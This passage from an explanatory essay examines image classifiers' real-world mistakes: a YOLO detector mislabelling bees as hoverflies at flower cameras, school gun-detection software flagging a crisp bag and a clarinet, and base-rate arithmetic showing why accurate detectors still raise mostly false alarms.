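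People who see a picture only briefly are therefore somewhat susceptible to patterns designed to fool networks. Because these patterns are adversarial examples rather than natural look-alikes, the result does not show how often a brief glimpse would make people mistake a hoverfly for a wasp. Even with a short display, people do not process a picture in a single pass as some networks do, because the brain keeps working on the picture after it disappears.

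The permitted answers matter as much as the time. The closest match among these experiments is between people asked whether a picture showed a living animal and the AlexNet tuned to separate animals from objects. Both had two possible answers, and both classed the look-alikes as objects. The comparison for illusory faces is much less fair. Hamilton and colleagues counted a detector as wrong when it did not report a face that people could see in an object, but that is the right result for a program meant to find human faces. The people who marked those faces also knew that the objects had no real ones.

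The great tits could look at a solid object from several sides, judge its size and return to it later, whereas a network such as VGG-19 receives one picture 224 pixels wide. But the plastic insects did not move, so the birds had to judge them without motion cues, as a classifier does with a still photograph.

In a fairer test, researchers would photograph the plastic insects from several sides, at a fixed scale, and train a classifier only on the plain fly and the wasp. They could then rank the intermediate insects by the classifier's score for "wasp" and compare this ranking with the order in which the great tits opened the dishes. Testing the classifier on the 31 mixed insects from the chick experiment would show whether it depends more on pattern than on colour.

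## Mistakes recorded from systems in use

Outside the laboratory, classifiers' mistakes cause wrong insect counts, mistaken police calls and false phone alerts. Ecologists can check an insect count by hand and publish an error rate. Security cameras' mistakes usually become known only when they cause trouble, so most of the evidence comes from news stories and lawsuits.

### Bees that a detector counted as flies

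In *Successes and limitations of pretrained YOLO detectors applied to unseen time-lapse images*, Ștefan, Stark and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on pictures from smartphones fixed 15 to 20 centimetres above flowers in and around Leipzig and Halle. The phones took a picture about every 1.6 seconds, for roughly an hour at each flower. People had already checked all 460,056 pictures and marked the insects and spiders, so the researchers could count the detector's mistakes.

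The researchers chose YOLOv5-small, a convolutional network, as the detector because it might run on cheap field equipment. It draws a box around each animal and assigns one of eight labels, such as fly, beetle or ant, with a single label for bees and wasps. It was trained on photographs that the public had posted on nature websites. Most animals that visited the flowers appeared in several pictures, and the researchers gave each animal the label with the highest confidence in any of its pictures.

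| Visitor | Number | Labelled bee or wasp | Labelled fly | Other label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee or wasp | 1,013 | 815 | 86 | 23 | 89 |
| fly | 145 | 11 | 97 | 9 | 28 |
| other | 123 | 8 | 2 | 59 | 54 |

Of the animals it found, the detector labelled 9.3% of the bees and wasps as flies, and 9.4% of the flies as bees or wasps. Bees and wasps outnumbered flies seven to one, so the detector added far more false flies to the count than it removed real ones. Of the 185 visitors it labelled as flies, only 97 were flies and nearly half were bees or wasps. An ecologist who relied on these labels would overestimate the number of flies by more than a quarter.

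### How much of this is mimicry

Many hoverflies resemble bees. *Eristalis* species look like honeybees, and *Volucella bombylans* looks like a red-tailed bumblebee. Of the 86 bees and wasps labelled as flies, 43 were honeybees and 23 were red-tailed bumblebees. Ștefan and colleagues conclude that mimicry most likely made the confusion worse.

Mimicry can explain why the detector mistakes a bee for a fly, even though it was the fly that evolved to look like the bee, because the resemblance can cause errors in both directions. A network that has learned from hoverfly photographs that flies can be brown, furry and banded may label a honeybee as a fly. A bird that made this mistake might get stung, but the network's training penalised mistaking a bee for a fly and a fly for a bee equally. Errors in both directions therefore show only that bees and flies share features, not which of the two is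 the mimic.

The mix of training pictures may also have contributed. The network had trained on 1,981 pictures of flies and 2,041 of bees and wasps, so its scores did not account for bees and wasps being more common. A 0.80 probability that a visitor is a fly means odds of 4 to 1. At flowers where bees and wasps are seven times as common as flies, the rule for combining cues changes those odds to 4 to 7, or a probability of 0.36, which makes "bee or wasp" the better label. This correction assumes that the network's confidence scores are accurate probabilities, and it would also mislabel some real flies as bees or wasps.

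The best evidence for mimicry is that the honeybees labelled as flies were as large and sharp in the pictures as those labelled correctly, and the detector was about as confident in both cases. Poor picture quality therefore doesn't explain these errors well. When the detector mislabelled a honeybee or red-tailed bumblebee, it labelled the insect a fly in 66 of 72 cases, compared with 16 of 24 for bees and wasps that hoverflies do not mimic.

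Ștefan and colleagues compared these shares with 50%, which assumes that a wrong label is as likely to be "fly" as all other labels combined. Comparing the shares with each other is more informative, because flies resemble bees somewhat even without mimicry. The difference between 92% and 67% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect size, since a small bee is easier to confuse with an ant or a beetle than a honeybee is.

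Mimicry can't explain all the errors. At least 16 of the 86 bees and wasps labelled as flies belonged to groups that hoverflies do not mimic, including eight sweat bees. The researchers attribute such errors to small, blurred images, but their tests found no significant difference in size or sharpness between these insects and the ones labelled correctly. Only six of the 11 flies labelled as bees or wasps were hoverflies. Experts could not identify the other five even to family, and these were smaller and blurrier than the flies the detector labelled correctly. It also failed to detect 117 bees, wasps and flies, more than the 97 it confused with each other.

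Retraining the detector without hoverfly pictures would be a more direct test. If training on those pictures causes the confusion, the new detector should label fewer honeybees as flies.

### The same detector on close-up photographs

The detector had done much better in an earlier test. In *YOLO object detection models can locate and classify broad groups*, Stark, Ştefan and colleagues (2023) trained three small detectors, including YOLOv5-small, and tested them on other photographs from the same websites as the training images. YOLOv5-small had an overall accuracy of 96%. The researchers expected hoverflies to be among the hardest cases, so they ran a separate test on 1,000 hoverfly pictures. They concluded that the model could accurately tell hoverflies from the bees and wasps they mimic.

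People who post insect photographs usually choose their best ones and crop them. In the website photographs used for training, the insect's box filled 34% of the area on average (median 29%), compared with 7.5% (median 2.8%) in the pictures from the flowers. The detector scales every picture to 640 pixels. If both the picture and the box are square, a typical insect would be about 340 pixels wide in a website photograph and 107 in a picture from the flowers, where its antennae would be less than a third as long.

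The 2023 result shows that this kind of network can separate hoverflies from bees when the details are easy to see, and the later one shows that this ability doesn't carry over well to fixed cameras. The missing detail only partly explains the drop, because people had told bees from flies in the same pictures, although they could also use the full-sized originals and the frames before and after.

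The rule for choosing a label may also have caused some mistakes. If the detector labels six pictures of a visitor "bee" with a confidence of 0.70 and a seventh "fly" with 0.75 (invented figures), the system records the visitor as a fly because that label has the highest confidence. Ștefan and colleagues suggest using a network that combines the views instead.

### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

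Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches images from ordinary security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), every school in the district has had the software since spring 2024, and it is connected to more than 7,000 cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos, and the software flagged him as possibly carrying a gun.

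The students later sued, and International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* gives details from their complaint. The software assigned the alert a confidence of 90%. Omnilert's own staff then looked at an image and approved the alert. The rest of the sequence comes from the school district, except for the time of dispatch, which is from the complaint:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
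| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | the first officer arrives |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its report at length. The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text message. The principal told them she noticed it only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

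By then, according to the complaint, at least six police cars had arrived. Officers, many with their guns drawn, had ordered the four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, but found no gun.

The software's mistake therefore did not cause the armed response by itself. Three people had recognised the error and corrected it within two minutes. The police set out 15 minutes after that because the principal, who had missed the correction, passed on the original alert. The district had sent it to her only for her information, but the procedure did not stop her from acting on it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the investigators' warning that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved.

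### What the software reacted to

The inspector general disputed headlines saying that the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and wrote that "the perceived threat was based on the student's hand movement", including its position and angle. The investigators described an unidentified item held at an angle near the hip or pocket and sticking out slightly beyond the fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. In the Newsweek article *What is Omnilalert?*, Matthews (2026) summarises the inspector general's explanation as a combination of hand movements, the object's position and its reflective surface.

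These explanations may all be partly right, but none of the accounts mentions an experiment to separate them. Omnilert could run the software on the same frames with the bag edited out, and again with the bag left in and the hand moved. If the alert disappeared only when the hand moved, the pose would be the main cause. The network could have learned to rely on the grip if most guns in its training pictures were in somebody's hand.

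People disagreed about whether the bag resembled a gun, so it is also unclear whether it counts as a look-alike. According to another article in The Baltimore Banner, the company said its reviewers looked at an image of "what appeared to be a firearm". The three officials who cancelled the alert evidently saw no threat in the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

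Allen and his friends are Black, and the investigators also considered complaints that the software flags students of colour more often. They found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't take race into account. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes for some groups, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish from dark hands in poor light. The published accounts don't compare the rates of false alerts between groups, which would test for this. Allen's grandfather told the Banner that he still believed race had played a part.

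### The company's reply and the lawsuit

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Both statements can be true because the system is designed to rely on people to reject the software's false alerts, although Omnilert's own reviewers approved this one.

The four students filed their suit on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such software until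 they have better procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

The students also allege that officials introduced the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, which led to the cancellation, so the dispute will probably be about whether the protocol was adequate and whether staff knew it. Staff told the inspector general's investigators that administrators were trained before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because there were no attendance records.

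Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that the company and the public agencies did not immediately respond to questions on the evening of the filing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Were 99% of the alerts false?

According to both Matthews and the Banner, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts in the county's schools required anyone to notify the police. The students' complaint instead cites the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also attributes that claim to the inspector general.

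The 1% figure doesn't measure the share of false alerts, which may still be very high. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. A toy pistol is a false alarm if the software is meant to find weapons, but a reasonable alert if it is meant to find things that look like weapons, and a school would probably want to know about it either way. The software could also correctly detect a police officer's holstered gun without anyone needing to call the police.

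Matthews also reports that 96% of the objects the software flagged never reached the schools, because the monitoring system filtered them out. Of every 1,000 objects flagged, then, about 40 led to an alert, and fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police. That works out at less than one police notification for every 2,500 objects flagged. (Newsweek says that its staff used an AI assistant to produce the article, so the 96% would be worth checking against the inspector general's report. The Banner separately confirms the figure of under 1%.)

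### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector could produce such figures, because almost none of the pictures it checks contain a gun. The figures therefore do not prove that the software is bad at recognising guns.

Suppose that a school district's cameras supply a million pictures a day and that 10 of them show a gun. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The detector catches 90% of the guns and raises a false alarm on only one in every 10,000 pictures without a gun. On an average day it flags nine guns and about 100 harmless pictures, so only about 8% of its alerts are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of pictures that show a gun, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of the other pictures that it flags,

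$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Ten guns a day is far more than a normal school district would see, so the next table uses the same detector but makes guns rarer. The last column adds reviewers who forward every alert for a real gun and reject 95% of the false alarms.

| Pictures showing a gun | Alerts that are right | Right after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 8.3% | 64% |
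| 1 a day | 0.9% | 15% |
| 1 every 100 days | 0.009% | 0.18% |

In the last row, the detector is the same and only the number of guns has changed. The reviewers still pass on about five false alarms every day and would see a real gun about once every 111 days.

A rough estimate for Baltimore County gives a similar result. It assumes 4,000 alerts, since The Banner reports only that the district's staff have received thousands since 2023. If those were the 4% that survived filtering, the software flagged about 100,000 objects. If it also checked one picture per second from each of 7,000 cameras, for eight hours a day over two 180-day school years, it checked about 73 billion pictures. Even if every flag was a mistake, the software wrongly flagged only about one picture in 700,000.

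The same reasoning applies to the 90% confidence of the Kenwood alert. If a network was trained on equal numbers of pictures with and without guns, a score of 90% means the odds that a picture from that collection shows a gun are 9 to 1. When only one picture in 100,000 shows a gun, the odds fall to about 9 in 100,000.

Only about 7% of the pictures from the flower cameras contained an insect or spider. The detector found about 59% of the animals, and it drew a box on 16 of 212 pictures of empty flowers, or 7.5%. Out of 1,000 pictures, it would correctly flag about 43 of the 73 with an animal and wrongly flag about 70 of the 927 without one, so more than half of the flagged pictures would be empty. This estimate is rough because the false alarm rate comes from only 212 pictures. An ecologist would still have far less to check, about 113 pictures instead of 1,000. Dismissing a false alarm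 takes the ecologist only a few seconds, but the same error rate might be unacceptable in a system that calls the police.

The formula assumes that false alarms occur at random, but the same look-alike can appear repeatedly. A student who carries the same instrument past the same camera every day may set off the detector every day.

The district could raise the confidence needed for an alert, but the detector would then miss more guns than it already does. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student while Omnilert's software was running. The company told Undark that the gun was not in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). An injured student has since sued Omnilert. According to his complaint, a spokesperson for the schools said that the gunman was not close enough to a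 camera for an accurate reading. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that, according to the complaint, Omnilert put warnings about false alerts on its website only after the shooting.

### A clarinet, and the people who check alerts

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown because a detection system had identified a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes, which supplied the system, trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Its analysts are supposed to check each detection before anyone alerts the school or the police. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, notes that this safeguard apparently failed.

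A clarinet is long, thin and dark, and its shape alone may have fooled the classifier. But the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose added to the resemblance, as it may have at Kenwood.

Human reviewers approved the alert in both cases. This may be partly because reviewers see the same picture as the software, so a second look doesn't help if the picture is too dark or blurred to show whether something is a gun. They also know that the software has flagged a gun, which may incline them to see one, and they have little time. Undark reports that capturing the image, checking it and sending officers is said to take less than five seconds in total. The Baltimore County officials who correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert took one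 to two minutes.

Adding a second group of reviewers helps less than the first group's rejection rate suggests, because the false alarms that reach the second group are the ones that looked most like guns to the first. In the invented example, the first group rejects 95% of 100 false alarms a day and passes on five. If the second group rejects only half of those, two or three a day still get through, compared with one every four days if it also rejected 95%.

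Districts can also limit who receives alerts. According to an article posted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union, Charles County in Maryland also uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team, not to principals. Its director of school safety and security says the district has had no false positives. Given the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County, it is hard to believe that the software has never flagged a harmless object in Charles County. The director more plausibly means that no false alert has led to a response. Under this arrangement, the Kenwood principal would not have received the alert and so could not have forwarded it.

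The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts (15 received the one from Kenwood), have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The students' lawyers suggest entering cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. The lawyers' proposal addresses the Kenwood failure more directly, because it would still work if somebody overlooked a message.

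None of this shows how often such systems make mistakes. ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or rate of false alarms, and the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". That total counts toy guns as successes, and it means little without the number of other objects, such as clarinets, that the system mistook for guns. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

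### Raccoons reported as bears

Several home security camera brands now use AI to write a short description of what has happened instead of just reporting movement, and customers check the descriptions themselves. A Wall Street Journal article from May 2026, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, collects some of the failures. A Long Island man's Ring camera reported "a dark-colored bear" walking across his paving, but the animal was a fat raccoon. Other customers' cameras mistook a dog, a fluttering flag, and a woman in brown clothes sweeping her porch for bears. A Wyze camera in Houston reported that a neighbour's house was on fire when a car's brake lights came on.

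The Ring system writes sentences, so it could have produced "raccoon" or "a dark animal, possibly a raccoon" instead of "bear". A fat raccoon looks something like a small bear, and the most obvious difference is size. A home camera is fixed and shows the same paving every day, so a system that used the paving to judge size could easily rule out a bear. It could also take into account that raccoons are far more common than bears in the suburbs of New York.

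Ring and Wyze both responded that the descriptions improve with customers' feedback. A Ring spokesman said that more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, but not how many of them use the AI descriptions, so outsiders can't work out an error rate. They can't estimate one from the news stories either, because people don't report correct descriptions to newspapers. If a million homes each received ten descriptions a day and 99.9% were correct (again, invented figures), 10,000 would still be wrong every day, and some of those would be funny or frightening.

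A couple in Maine tested their Blink camera by having the husband stand in front of it in a mask of Pennywise, the killer clown from a horror film. The camera sent an alert that a person was standing on the porch and looking around. The alert was correct but left out the mask, which most homeowners would probably want to know about.
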